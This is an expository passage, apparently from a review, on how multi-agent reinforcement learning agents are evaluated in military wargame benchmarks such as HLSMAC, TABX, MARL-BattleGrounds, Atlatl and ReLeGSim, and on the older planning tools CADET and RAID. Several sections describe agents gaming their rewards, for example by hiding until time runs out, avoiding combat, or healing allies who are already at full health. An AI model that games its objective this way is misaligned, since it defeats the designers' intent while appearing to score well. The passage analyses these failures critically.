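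Ability use was the weakest predictor of winning, but it separated the human from the algorithms. In the scenario "Shut the Door to Catch the Thief", the friendly side can lower a barrier to let the enemy in and raise it again to trap them. The human lowered it once and raised it once. Two algorithms used these abilities 600 times per battle and never won, while the most successful algorithm used them 31 times and won 84 per cent of its battles. In another scenario, 20 of the 21 algorithms used the key ability exactly once per battle, as the human did, yet their win rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The count does not record whether a unit used its ability at the right moment.

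### Besieging Wei to rescue Zhao

In 354 BC, the state of Wei besieged the capital of Zhao. Zhao's allies attacked Wei's capital, forcing the besiegers to hurry home, and ambushed them on the way. In the HLSMAC version, 14 enemy units attack the friendly base. Seven friendly Zealots, which fight at close quarters, are too far away to save it. If they approach the enemy's command centre, all the attackers turn back. The faster ones arrive first, so the Zealots can fight them a few at a time. The friendly side wins by destroying the command centre or killing all 14 attackers, provided its own base survives.

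| Player | Win rate | Target proximity | Critical target damage | Unit survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 226 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| dTAPE | 100% | 339 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RESZ | 78% | 368 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| QPLEX | 0% | 196 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| IQL | 0% | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Unit survival and win rate often differed sharply. Nine of the 21 algorithms kept all their Zealots alive, but eight of those nine never won. One of the eight was IQL, whose Zealots hardly moved towards the command centre and never came near it. The human won with three of seven Zealots surviving, a rate of 0.43. A ranking by friendly losses would put IQL level with dTAPE, which won every battle, and well ahead of the human.

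IQL's failure is clear from its target proximity and damage, but these measures do not explain why QPLEX failed. QPLEX nearly matched the human on every measure in the table except win rate. The human's damage came to only 57 per cent of the command centre's health, so the human must have won by killing all 14 enemy units, which QPLEX never did. In at least 42 per cent of QPLEX's battles some Zealots were still alive at the end, so it must have lost those battles by losing the base or running out of time.

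None of the five measures counts enemy losses in this scenario. A kill count would have shown whether QPLEX usually killed 13 of the 14 enemy units or only two, which matters to a researcher deciding what to fix. The new measures cannot replace casualty counts here and work best alongside them.

Another scenario, "To Catch Something, First Let It Go", makes casualties part of the intended solution. The friendly side has 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast units, and the enemy has tanks in a strong defensive position. The enemy leaves that position only after the tanks kill at least three Zerglings, so a team that lures the enemy out can finish with a survival rate of at most 0.875. The human player won with a survival rate of 0.33. None of the 21 algorithms won, although all of them had survival rates of at least 0.95.

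The reward may have encouraged this caution. A team earned 200 points for a win and lost points for each friendly death, but there was no separate penalty for defeat. A team could therefore finish below zero if it attacked and failed, but with zero if it never approached the tanks.

### Rules against hiding

Designers of other benchmarks noticed that their agents avoided combat, as the squads in *AGAMOTTO* did, and changed the rules or the reward. TABX is a battle simulator in which researchers can easily change the units, terrain and opponents. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, reward every agent on a team according to this formula:

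Reward = change in (average friendly health − average enemy health)

Each unit's health is measured as a share of its own maximum. Both sides start at full health, so without discounting, the rewards over a whole battle add up to the final difference between the two sides' average health. When an enemy recovers health, the agents lose the points they earned by hurting it, so the trick with the regenerating shields would earn nothing.

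The formula has a drawback as a measure of losses because it counts each unit as one, regardless of its health. The weakest fighter in melee, the Farmer, has 60 points of health and the Mammoth has 685, so a point of damage to a Farmer counts about 11 times as much as a point of damage to a Mammoth.

Agents also receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Lee and colleagues found that the penalty for losing often made agents so cautious that they avoided combat. They therefore added a rule that when time runs out, the team with the higher average health wins, and if the averages are equal, the learning team loses. Two teams that never meet both finish at full health, so the learning team loses if it hides until time runs out.

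Suppose, for example, that the winner of a fight always finishes with half its health. A victory then scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points and a defeat scores −1.5. If a tie scored 0, a team would do better to fight only if its chance of winning exceeded one in two. When a tie scores −1, the team does better to fight if its chance of winning exceeds one in six. As in Razish, discounting weakens the effect in long battles.

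A team can still win under this rule by landing one hit and then staying out of reach, because average health decides the winner when time runs out. The time limit works differently in the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Result when time runs out | Can a team win by taking a small lead and then hiding? |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Defeat | No |
| Two-Bridge | Defeat, −15 points | No |
| TABX | Higher average health wins; a tie is a defeat | Yes |
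| MARL-BattleGrounds | Draw, 0 points | No |

In Two-Bridge, a team can win either by reaching an unguarded beacon or by destroying the enemy, and the benchmark reports these victories separately. It also distinguishes defeat in combat from running out of time. The final penalty is 10 points for defeat and 15 for running out of time, so a failed attack receives a better final reward than doing nothing. That may be sensible for training, but most commanders would not order an attack on that basis.

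*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between teams of five agents with different roles, including a Priest who heals the others. A kill earns one point, or two if the victim dies in the strip at its own end of the map. Dead agents return after a short wait, and the first team to reach 20 points with a lead wins. Teams learned to hide in their home strip even though a death there gives the opponent double points. The researchers stopped this by adding a penalty for standing there to the training reward.

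The researchers also found that most of the Priest's healing went to allies at full health. Total healing would have looked impressive in a results table, even though most of it restored no health. They changed the reward to count only healing that restored missing health, much as TABX counts only lasting changes in health.

TABX corrects the problem with a tie-breaking rule that changes who wins, which affects both training and the published win rate. MARL-BattleGrounds instead uses a penalty that affects only training. This makes it easier to tell whether the correction worked, because researchers can compare agents trained with and without the penalty on the same score.

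### Thousands of measures per game

MARL-BattleGrounds can record 11,192 values per game, and 81 per cent of them specify who did what to whom. These records address the weakness that the SMAC incident exposed, because they link each kill to the agent responsible.

These measures also help to locate failures. Hawili and colleagues built eight nearly lost positions, each with a known way to win, and gave them to their nine strongest teams, six learned and three scripted. The teams won 23 of 18,432 games, no more than luck would explain. In one position the Priest starts with a single point of health, and the Priest was the victim in 97 per cent of the defeats there. The victim's identity points to a skill the teams lacked, protecting a weak teammate for the first few moments, which total losses would not have revealed.

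The researchers then compared the nine teams' habits with their Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results against the other teams. Stronger teams did not kill faster, with a rank correlation of 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. They did die less often, with a correlation of −0.83. Friendly losses seem to track skill in this game because it awards points for kills, so every death brings the other team closer to victory. The relationship could be much weaker in a game about holding ground.

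Testing many measures also produces false leads. Hawili and colleagues tested 138 team measures on only nine teams. Even if none of the measures were related to strength, about seven would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After correcting for this, the researchers found one reliable trend, that the three weakest teams relied more on one ability for their kills. They treat the other trends, including the one for deaths, as exploratory.

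Even a detailed record can miss problems that a human teammate notices. The game's lead developer, an experienced player, took over one role beside four agents from the top-rated team. This mixed team won two of three games, and its scores were within the range that the agents achieved alone. But the developer gave the partnership the lowest possible marks for trust, predictability and how smoothly they worked together. One person's opinion after three games is weak evidence about human players in general, but it does show that a team can score normally while its human member finds the partnership unworkable.

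### Victory conditions without a commander

These measures are proxies. Agents that spend a long time near a target may be besieging it or hesitating, and agents with a high survival rate may have fought well or stayed away from the fighting. Using several measures makes it harder for a bad policy to score well on all of them, and helps researchers find sooner which recordings to watch. But the designers still choose what to count based on what they think the battle is for. Lee and colleagues explicitly discourage anyone from using TABX results as evidence of military capability.

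None of the benchmarks gives the agents an order that states a commander's intent. The nearest equivalent is a short prompt that Hong and colleagues wrote for GPT-3.5, an older language model. They tested it separately from the 21 learning algorithms, which received only observations and rewards. For the siege scenario, the prompt gave the name of the stratagem and the location of the enemy base. GPT-3.5 described its task as defending the friendly base, and it lost without its Zealots ever coming near the command centre.

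The missing order matters most when an agent wins in an unexpected way. In the scenario "Secretly March to Chencang", four enemy units attack the friendly base, and 16 Zerglings are supposed to slip past them and destroy the enemy's command centre. The algorithm RIIT won 93 per cent of its battles without using this stratagem. It sent a few Zerglings to distract most of the enemy while the rest attacked one unit at a time. Its average damage to the command centre was 0.32, so it destroyed the building in at most 32 per cent of its battles. If the damage and win rate cover the same battles, RIIT won at least 61 per cent of them by killing all four enemy units.

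The algorithm dTAPE had a win rate of only 49 per cent but did more than twice as much damage to the command centre as RIIT did. RIIT would be the better choice if a commander had ordered the Zerglings to protect their own base, but most of its victories would have fallen short if the purpose was to put the enemy's headquarters out of action before a larger attack.

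## Atlatl and ReLeGSim: different tactics learned in grid wargames

Agents can reach similar casualty figures with quite different tactics, and wargames on simple grids make these differences easier to study. Atlatl is a wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School. ReLeGSim, which Airbus Defence and Space developed with the German armed forces, simulates battalion-level combat.

### Strength points and cities

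Atlatl's board consists of hexagons. The two sides take turns, called phases, in which each of a side's units can move or attack. The map has water, rough ground and urban hexagons, which stand for cities. The combat model is deterministic and deliberately simple so that researchers can try out learning methods quickly.

Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, describe how they score a game. Each unit starts with 100 points of strength. Blue gains a point for every point of damage it does to Red and loses one for every point it suffers. A unit whose strength falls below 50 leaves the board, and the other side receives its remaining points, so destroying a unit is always worth 100 points in total. A map with one city adds 24 points per phase for the side that controls it:

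Score = 24 × (phases Blue controls the city − phases Red controls it) + damage to Red − damage to Blue

On maps with two cities, each city is worth 12 points per phase. A side keeps a city after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters, so driving through an undefended city earns as many points as garrisoning it.

Games last 40 phases. If Blue takes the only city in phase 7 and keeps it to the end, it earns 34 × 24 = 816 points, more than it would earn by destroying eight Red units. An agent with six units could lose five of them capturing the city early and still finish well ahead. Blue could score 480 either by controlling the city for 20 phases longer than Red with equal losses, or by doing 480 more points of damage than it suffered in a game where neither side took the city.

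A force whose units all finish with 50 points has lost half its strength, but a count of lost units would be zero.

### Massing and economising force

Mass and economy of force are two principles of war that armies teach. Mass means concentrating combat power at the decisive place and time, and economy of force makes this possible by using as little as possible elsewhere. Boron and Darken (2020) found in *Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations* that changing only the discount factor could shift an agent's learned behaviour between such principles.

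A lower discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Blue has two units near the end of a game. One Red unit is within range, and an empty city is one move further away. Blue can choose between two tactics:

- **Massing:** both units attack at once. They destroy the Red unit for 100 points and suffer 20 points of damage, so Blue gains 80 points immediately and nothing on the next step.
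- **Economising:** one unit holds Red off in an even exchange of damage, which earns nothing. On the next step the other unit takes the city and controls it for the last four phases, which earns 4 × 24 = 96 points.

If we count the city's points as a single reward on the second step, massing is worth 80 points and economising is worth 96γ. With γ = 0.93, economising is worth 89.3 points and the agent learns to split its force. With γ = 0.8, economising is worth only 76.8 points and the agent learns to mass. Massing is worth more whenever γ is below 80 ÷ 96, or about 0.83.

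A casualty-based metric would distinguish the two tactics, because only massing destroys the Red unit. But it would rank massing higher, even though massing scores 16 points less in the game.

In other battles, different tactics could produce identical casualties. Suppose each side has six units. In one battle, all six Blue units attack together, destroy three Red units and lose one, and the rest of Red withdraws. In another, a single Blue unit delays three Red units on a flank until they destroy it, while the other five Blue units destroy the remaining three. Blue loses one unit and Red loses three in both battles. A researcher could tell them apart by counting how many Blue units were within range of each target, or by marking on a map where each unit was destroyed.

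In the second battle, Blue applies both principles at once by committing few forces to the flank and concentrating the rest elsewhere. An agent that applies only one principle may have learned a tactic that works in its training scenarios but fails in others.

### Commander, manager and operator

Early agents in Atlatl learned to fight in small scenarios but did poorly in larger ones. As the board and the forces grow, an agent has to learn about many more situations from a limited number of games. In their 2024 paper, Black and Darken proposed to divide the work among three levels, as an army does:

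- **The commander** sees a coarse summary of the whole board, for example a 20 × 20 map reduced to 5 × 5 squares. It would set the posture, such as offensive or defensive, and assign groups of units to areas or tasks.
- **The manager** sees a somewhat finer summary and sends its group to an objective area.
- **The operator** controls one unit. It sees its immediate surroundings in detail and receives only rough information about what lies further away.

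Only operators move pieces on the board. The researchers planned to train one level at a time while keeping the others fixed, because an agent has trouble learning when the agents above and below it keep changing their behaviour.

An operator would also choose among several ready-made behaviours. For each one, a neural network predicts the final score if Blue keeps playing that way against a particular opponent, and the operator uses the one with the highest prediction. In tests, this method scored 62.6 per cent higher than the best single behaviour. Adding behaviours that were weak overall also helped, probably because each worked well in a few situations. Because the network predicts the game score, a behaviour that sacrifices units to take cities can still be chosen.

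However, the complete hierarchy did not improve performance in initial tests, according to Black's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*.

### A learned manager with scripted units

The same dissertation contains a simpler design, which Black and Darken published separately in December 2025. Their "hybrid agent" uses an RL manager to choose where a group of three units should go and hand-written rules to control how each unit moves and fights.

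The manager chooses among 49 objective areas, each made up of a central hexagon and the two rings around it. Units outside their area move towards it and attack any enemy that comes within range. Once inside, they follow a script based only on what is in the area. The manager chooses again when all its surviving units have arrived.

At each decision, the manager receives this reward:

Reward = max(R − P, 0) × (current strength ÷ original strength) + B

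*R* is the score that the manager's units have accumulated from kills, losses and cities. *P* is a penalty of 25 points for choosing the same objective area as another manager. *B* is a bonus of 25 points at the end of the game. The researchers found that this bonus discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn.

Friendly losses can count twice in this formula. Suppose a manager's three units start with 300 points of strength. If its first decision earns 60 points without any damage, the reward is 60. If its units instead do 160 points of damage and lose one 100-point unit, *R* is again 60, but the reward falls to 60 × 200 ÷ 300 = 40.

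In a bad defeat, further losses hardly affect the reward. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so a decision that loses 200 points earns the same as one that gains nothing. The damage lowers the manager's rewards only later, because every further reward shrinks with its reduced strength. An agent could therefore be careful with its units while winning and careless while losing, and average losses would combine the two behaviors.

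The penalty *P* discourages massing, since two managers that send their groups to the same area lose 25 points each. They can avoid the penalty and still keep their groups close by choosing neighbouring areas, which overlap. Another rule encourages massing within each group. A manager waits for all three of its units to arrive before it gives a new order, so the units tend to stay together even if the manager has learned nothing. A comparison with a manager that chose areas at random would have shown how much of the hybrid's success came from this grouping.

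### The hybrid's results

Black and Darken trained managers for 10 million steps against a scripted opponent on boards of 10 × 10 hexagons. Each side had six or nine units. If one side had fewer units, the cities were on its half of the board. The scripted opponent chooses an offensive or defensive posture by comparing the strength of the two sides. It attacks a random enemy within range and otherwise moves according to its distance from enemies and cities.

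The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, each producing a different set of ten scenarios. For comparison, they trained RL agents that controlled individual units directly and let the scripted agent play against itself. Each average below comes from 100,000 games against the scripted opponent.

| Seed | Scripted agent | Individual RL agent | Hybrid agent | Hybrid's lead over script |
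|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 | 712.0 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 | 734.8 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 | 418.3 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 | 130.5 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 | 230.2 |

The hybrid beat the scripted agent with every seed, by 445 points on average. Black and Darken give the scripted agent's overall mean as −0.9, but the five values in their table average 44.8, so the hybrid's lead is somewhat smaller than their summary suggests.

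They report *p*-values below 0.001 for every comparison, but such values are easy to obtain with 100,000 games and apply only to these five agents. There are only five results from which to estimate how well the method would work with a new seed. Treating the five leads as a sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 105 to 786 points, so the method very probably helps, but by an uncertain amount. The hybrid's scores also varied widely between games. The standard errors imply standard deviations of about 760 to 1,075 points, more than its average lead.

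Black and Darken say that the hybrid destroyed more Red strength, lost fewer Blue units, and captured cities earlier and held them longer. They do not publish separate figures, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the score. For the fifth individual agent, at least 151 points of the average deficit must have come from Red's control of cities, because losing all nine units would subtract at most 900 points.

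The discount factor may explain part of the individual agents' failure. Both kinds of agent apparently trained with γ = 0.93, but they make decisions at different rates. With six units, an individual agent makes six decisions in each Blue phase. If a city is five Blue phases away, the agent makes about 30 decisions before it gets any reward for the city, and discounting leaves only 11 per cent of that reward's value (0.93³⁰). A manager can cover the whole journey with one decision, so the reward keeps nearly all its value. Black and Darken attribute the hybrid's success mainly to managers having fewer situations and choices to learn. Training the individual agents with a higher discount factor would help separate the two explanations.

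### Familiar and unseen scenarios

The hybrid's scores are weak evidence of how well it would do in scenarios it has not seen. Black and Darken tested each agent against the same opponent and with the same scenario seed as in training. If the cycle of ten scenarios also stayed the same, each agent was tested on ten battles that it had already practised about 10,000 times each. An agent could do well in such a test by memorising which areas to occupy on the ten maps.

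The researchers already had the data for a better test. They could have run each agent on the scenarios from the other four seeds. Good results would have been evidence of general skill at placing units. Playing against a new opponent would have tested whether the manager had learned sound tactics or only found a weakness in one script.

The 2024 experiments had a similar limitation. Black and Darken trained two individual agents for 2 million steps on a single scenario with two to four units per side and tested them on the same scenario. The agent that saw the whole board averaged 1,096 points and the one that saw only its surroundings averaged 1,071, both above the scripted agent's 814. The researchers left open whether the agents' ability would carry over to other starting positions.

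In 2025, the individual agents lost heavily to the same kind of script. The games had become larger and more varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. But it suggests that beating a script on one familiar map is weak evidence of tactical skill.

### An opponent that spoils the wargame

An agent that plays well can still be a poor opponent for people. Rood (2022) examined how an intelligent agent playing the opposing force can make a wargame fail in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Rood also compared a hierarchy of agents with a standard RL agent in increasingly complicated games and found that the hierarchy did not perform well enough for large wargames.

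Armed forces use wargames for training, planning and research, and a Red agent that maximizes its score may serve none of these purposes. Suppose officers play a game to practise a river crossing. A Red agent that exploits a gap in the rules to destroy Blue's bridging units on the first turn would have an excellent exchange ratio, but the officers would learn nothing about crossing rivers. An agent that retreats whenever Blue approaches might keep its losses low but give the officers no opponent to fight. In a game about a particular country's army, Red has to fight as that army would, even where an algorithm could find better tactics than its doctrine prescribes.

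A strong and unusual opponent can help planners see how their plan might fail. Whether Red's behaviour is a fault therefore depends on the game's purpose, which Red's casualty figures don't show.

Rood proposes putting such agents through the US Department of Defense's verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a model works as its designers specified, and validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the model for a particular purpose. An agent could pass for one kind of wargame and fail for another even if its win rate were the same in both.

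### What ReLeGSim rewards

In ReLeGSim, the attacker must take an area within a time limit and the defender must hold it. Each side commands up to ten companies, usually eight combat and two reconnaissance, and sees only the enemies its own units have found. Each side can also call for artillery, combat helicopters and aircraft, which may take up to 15 minutes to have an effect.

*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first reward function. The agent received a small reward for each step towards the target area and a small penalty for each step away. It received a large reward for capturing the area in time, the size of which depended on how many friendly units survived.

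Tying the reward for survival to capturing the area discourages the kind of avoidance that the squads in *AGAMOTTO* learned. Suppose a capture is worth 100 points multiplied by the share of the force still alive. An attacker that takes the area with half its companies alive earns 50 points, while one that only hides its companies earns nothing for their survival.

The reward became harder to manage when the developers wanted agents to follow a prepared plan. They added points for staying near an assigned route and deductions for leaving it. The reward function eventually had more than 200 lines of code, and its parts conflicted. For example, an agent that tried to limit its losses had a reason not to press the attack that the plan required.

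### Why trained units behave unrealistically

Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, list four reasons why trained units may behave unrealistically or break tactical rules:

- **Limited training data.** The simulated battles may not cover the full range of situations, so the agent learns only some of the behaviour that a real unit needs.
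- **Limited exploration.** Restrictions on what units may do can prevent the agent from discovering useful actions.
- **Badly defined rewards.** If the agent earns points only for eliminating enemies, it may neglect its objectives and its own casualties.
- **Bias.** Training battles that favour certain strategies or capabilities teach the agent to favour them too.

An agent rewarded only for kills produces good figures for enemy losses because it was trained to increase them. Friendly losses may be high, but they may be low if the enemy is weak or Blue can shoot from far away. Both casualty figures then look excellent, even if the agent has left the target area in enemy hands.

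Casualties are even less informative about the other three problems. An agent that has only practised frontal attacks against a passive defender may win with few losses until it meets a defender who manoeuvres. The developers recommend supplementing RL with expert knowledge or hand-written rules. Their papers do not include officers' ratings of the agents' realism, similar to those instructor pilots have given air combat agents.

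In an earlier paper, *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) explain why even a well-designed reward may lead to unrealistic tactics. They point out that strong game-playing agents often win by controlling individual units faster than human commanders could. They want a strategy that would work outside the simulation, even if another scores higher inside it. They also warn against rewarding every detail of the expected behaviour, because the agent would then find no new tactics.

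### Orders a human can check

In the first version of ReLeGSim, the agent directed the companies' movements itself, choosing from 58,000 actions at every step. In 2022, the developers let it write short orders instead, using up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. One example is "Company 2_110 and Company 2_115 attack left comprehensive Enemy 1". Hand-written rules then carried out each order. An operator could read, judge and replace the orders in real time.

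The new agent reached similar performance with about 38 per cent as much training. As the developers acknowledge, this is not a fair test of the language itself, because the rules that carried out the orders now handled much of the detail.

Readable orders show much of what a casualty count leaves out. In the example above, a reader can see that two companies are attacking the same enemy from the left. If six of eight companies receive orders to attack that enemy, the reader can tell before anyone fires that the agent is massing its force. An officer can also compare the orders with the mission. If every order names an enemy unit and none sends a company to the target area, something is probably wrong with the reward, even if the agent wins with few losses.

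However, an order does not show why the agent gave it. "Attack left" may be an attempt to outflank the enemy or a habit from earlier maps. Readers also need to check what the units do, because they may carry out an order badly under the game's rules. A valid sentence can also be a bad order. In one preliminary exercise, the developers rewarded the agent only for writing valid sentences, and it learned to do so almost perfectly without playing any battles.

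By 2023, the operator could also give the agent a priority in words. The same policy moved its companies differently when told to attack as quickly as possible than when told to keep its own losses low. The developers say that the cautious approach is usually the better strategy, but they illustrate the difference with maps of movements and give no loss figures. Loss figures would have measured fairly well how closely the agent followed the instruction to limit losses. To judge how closely it followed the instruction to attack quickly, a reader would need to know how long the attack took and whether it succeeded.

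Maps of where units move and fight can also reveal tactics that the agent doesn't describe in words. In the 2022 experiments, the developers ran thousands of battles and mapped them this way. They found that a partly trained agent attacked mostly from the front, while the final one approached from the north or south to improve its chance of winning. A lower loss count would have shown an improvement, but not that the agent had learned to attack from a flank.

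### Agents that cannot leave the plan

Möbius and colleagues dropped written orders in the version they described in 2025 because the number of possible sentences had slowed learning and too many orders were invalid. The agent now selects a company, then an action such as moving, observing or requesting fire support, and then a place or target. An observer can still understand these choices fairly easily.

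The developers also stopped relying on rewards to make agents follow a plan. Instead, the simulator removes every action the plan does not allow, a method called action masking. If a company has to follow a certain route, the agent cannot choose a destination away from it. Möbius and colleagues report that this worked where rewards had failed, although they give no figures directly comparing the two methods. Training took 12 days and progressed from one attacker without an opponent to battles with up to seven units per side.

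The developers use the agent to test plans that people have drawn on a map, and record mission success, losses and duration over many battles. Masking forces the agent to follow each plan, so when the same agent carries out several plans, differences in losses are evidence about the plans. This evidence is imperfect because the agent may be better at the kinds of attack it has practised most. Following a plan also doesn't show that the agent has understood it, since the agent can't disobey.

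This seriously limits how well an agent can be judged by the commander's intent, which matters most when the plan no longer fits the situation. Möbius and colleagues note that masking can prevent an agent from leaving a route to avoid a threat or seize an opportunity. If a masked company drives into an ambush and is destroyed, the casualty table shows one lost unit, but a human company commander might have seen the ambush, taken another road and still reached the target area in time.

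## RAID and CADET: battle scores beside expert judgement

Two US military programmes of the early 2000s tested planning software against experienced officers. In CADET, officers graded written plans without knowing whether people or software had produced them. In RAID, commanders fought simulated battles with advice from either the software or a human staff, and a formula scored each battle on casualties and other factors. CADET applied rules written from expert knowledge, and RAID searched through possible moves and countermoves. Neither used reinforcement learning (RL), so their results are not evidence of how well RL agents fight, but the experiments are useful models for testing machine-made plans.

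### From a commander's sketch to a detailed plan

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, automated one of the slowest parts of Army planning. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains that a commander first sketches an operation and describes its main movements and objectives. The staff then works out which unit does what, when and by which route. It records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics as rows.

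CADET turned a sketch of 2 to 20 main tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. It split each task into smaller ones by rule, assigned them to units, found routes and estimated losses and supplies. It also planned for the enemy's response. For example, if one Blue unit had to pass through another's positions, one rule added Red artillery fire on the passing unit and another added Blue fire against that artillery.

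When a plan broke a constraint, for instance because supplies ran short, CADET marked the problem and let the user decide what to do. Its developers had found that officers sometimes accepted such a risk to reach their objective. CADET also took the purpose of the operation from the commander's sketch, so tests of it measured how well it turned a human idea into a detailed plan.

### Grading plans without knowing their author

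In an experiment first reported in 2002, the developers used five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and the matrices that the staffs had written by hand. They estimate that each matrix took four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. CADET planned the same attacks from the same sketches, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. This took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, a fortieth of the staffs' time.

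Kott and colleagues compare the experiment to a Turing test, although their judges graded the plans rather than guessing whether a person or a machine had made them. To keep opinions about computers from affecting the grades, the researchers prepared every plan in two styles. Each human plan appeared in the staff's own style and again with standardised terms and corrected spelling. Each CADET plan appeared as the program had written it and again with added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms. Five scenarios in four versions made 20 packages.

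Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly on active duty, graded four packages each and never saw the same scenario twice. They gave one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, where 5 meant the typical quality of current practice. They also compared each plan with typical Army products. No question was directly about the commander's intent. Goecks and Waytowich later said that COA-GPT's plans served the commander's intent, but they did not have officers rate those plans.

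| Plans | Mean grade |
|---|---|
| Human staff, both styles | 4.4 |
| CADET, both styles | 4.2 |
| Human staff, original style | 3.9 |
| CADET, original style | 4.4 |

If both styles received the same number of grades, the human plans in the machine-like style averaged about 4.9, a full point higher than the same plans in the staff's own style. Presentation therefore made a bigger difference than authorship. With only about nine evaluations per version, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to put all plans in the same format before grading.

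### What a null difference can prove

Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET was much faster without any loss of quality. The grades support the speed claim better than the quality claim. Nine judges with four packages each made 36 evaluations, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If half the evaluations were of CADET plans and all were independent, the uncertainty in the difference is:

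Standard error = 2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for CADET's plans then runs from about 1.5 points worse than the staffs' plans to 1.1 points better. The experiment makes a very large gap unlikely, but CADET's plans could still have been a point worse. Narrowing the interval to half a point on either side would take about 123 evaluations of each kind of plan.

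The human staffs' plans and CADET's plans received equal grades, but both averages were below 5, so the judges considered both kinds of plan slightly worse than typical practice.

Hiding the author removed one source of bias but caused another problem. Some judges strongly disliked CADET's long matrices, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on so much detail. The program had needed less than two minutes, so that objection was mistaken, although a matrix too long to read quickly is a real fault in a command post.

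### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

CADET was also part of a larger planning system that the Army tested at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The original report on the test, *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), describes eight officers in two groups of four, although Kott and colleagues describe two teams of eight. The officers were majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service.

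After a day of training, one group planned a brigade operation by hand and the other used the software. The next day the groups swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each time, both groups had to produce three candidate plans and a detailed matrix for the one they thought best. The swap was sensible because a stronger group might otherwise have made its method look better.

The officers using the software changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in its matrices, and the researchers estimated that it could save several hours of analysis. All the plans had roughly the same estimated mission time and friendly losses, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, since very different plans can have the same expected losses. Some of the estimates also came from the software itself, so they were not an independent check on its work.

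Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical relevance for their results. They ran too few trials, could not rule out the effect of personalities, and changed the groups' experience by swapping their roles. They found no evidence that the software made plans more predictable or less imaginative, but four planning sessions were probably too few to reveal such an effect.

The Army has recently run a similar comparison with newer AI. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents. With only one team on each side, the students' own ability could explain much of any difference. Such tests also cover only part of planning. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on another experiment, in which six AI tools generated courses of action. This is one of 13 steps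 towards an executable plan in the planning framework behind the experiment, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### RAID's predictions and the human staff's

RAID, short for Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making, was a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its software predicted what an enemy would do next and recommended moves for the friendly side, Blue. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. Blue had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and Red had 20 teams of three fighters who used insurgent tactics. They fought for about two hours in one square kilometre of a simulated city, with people commanding both sides.

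In half the battles, RAID advised the Blue commander. In the other half, a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts gave the same kind of advice. The commander "without RAID" therefore had more help than a commander at this level would normally have during a battle.

The researchers arranged the battles in pairs. In each pair, the same commander fought the same mission from the same starting positions, once with RAID and once with the staff, several days apart. The order varied between pairs. Red's players did not know which adviser they were facing. The game paused every 15 minutes for new predictions covering the next half hour.

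The simulator recorded where every Red team went, so the researchers could check the predictions without asking anyone's opinion. On average, the staff's errors in predicting locations were twice as large as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised or unenthusiastic Red teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. It detected four of Red's nine feints and the staff detected three, but that difference is too small to mean much.

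*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015), a later review of the programme, reports that battle scores improved as estimates of Red's positions became more accurate. This supports the expectation that better predictions help a commander, but accuracy may not have caused all of the improvement, because a Red force that moves in an obvious way is easier both to predict and to beat.

### A weighted score for the whole battle

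RAID's battle score combined four elements: Blue's progress towards its mission, the number of Red fighters killed, Blue's own losses, and collateral casualties, the people outside the fight whom it kills or injures. In simplified form:

Score = *a* × mission progress + *b* × Red killed − *c* × Blue losses − *d* × collateral casualties

The published reward functions for TigerClaw and *AGAMOTTO* have no term for collateral casualties, so an agent trained on them would not be penalized for killing civilians.

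The weights varied with the type of mission. When Blue had to defend several buildings, the score depended heavily on how quickly Blue reached them and how little enemy fire they received. Commanders sometimes left one building unprotected to defend the others better. A score based only on losses could not have reflected their success in keeping the other buildings safe.

Experts in military operations reviewed the weights, though Ownby and Kott do not say who set them. Expert judgement therefore entered RAID's score before the fighting, as general rules about what mattered. CADET's judges looked at each finished plan and could object to something nobody had anticipated. RAID's fixed formula applies the same standard to every battle, but it leaves out any mistake that it has no term for.

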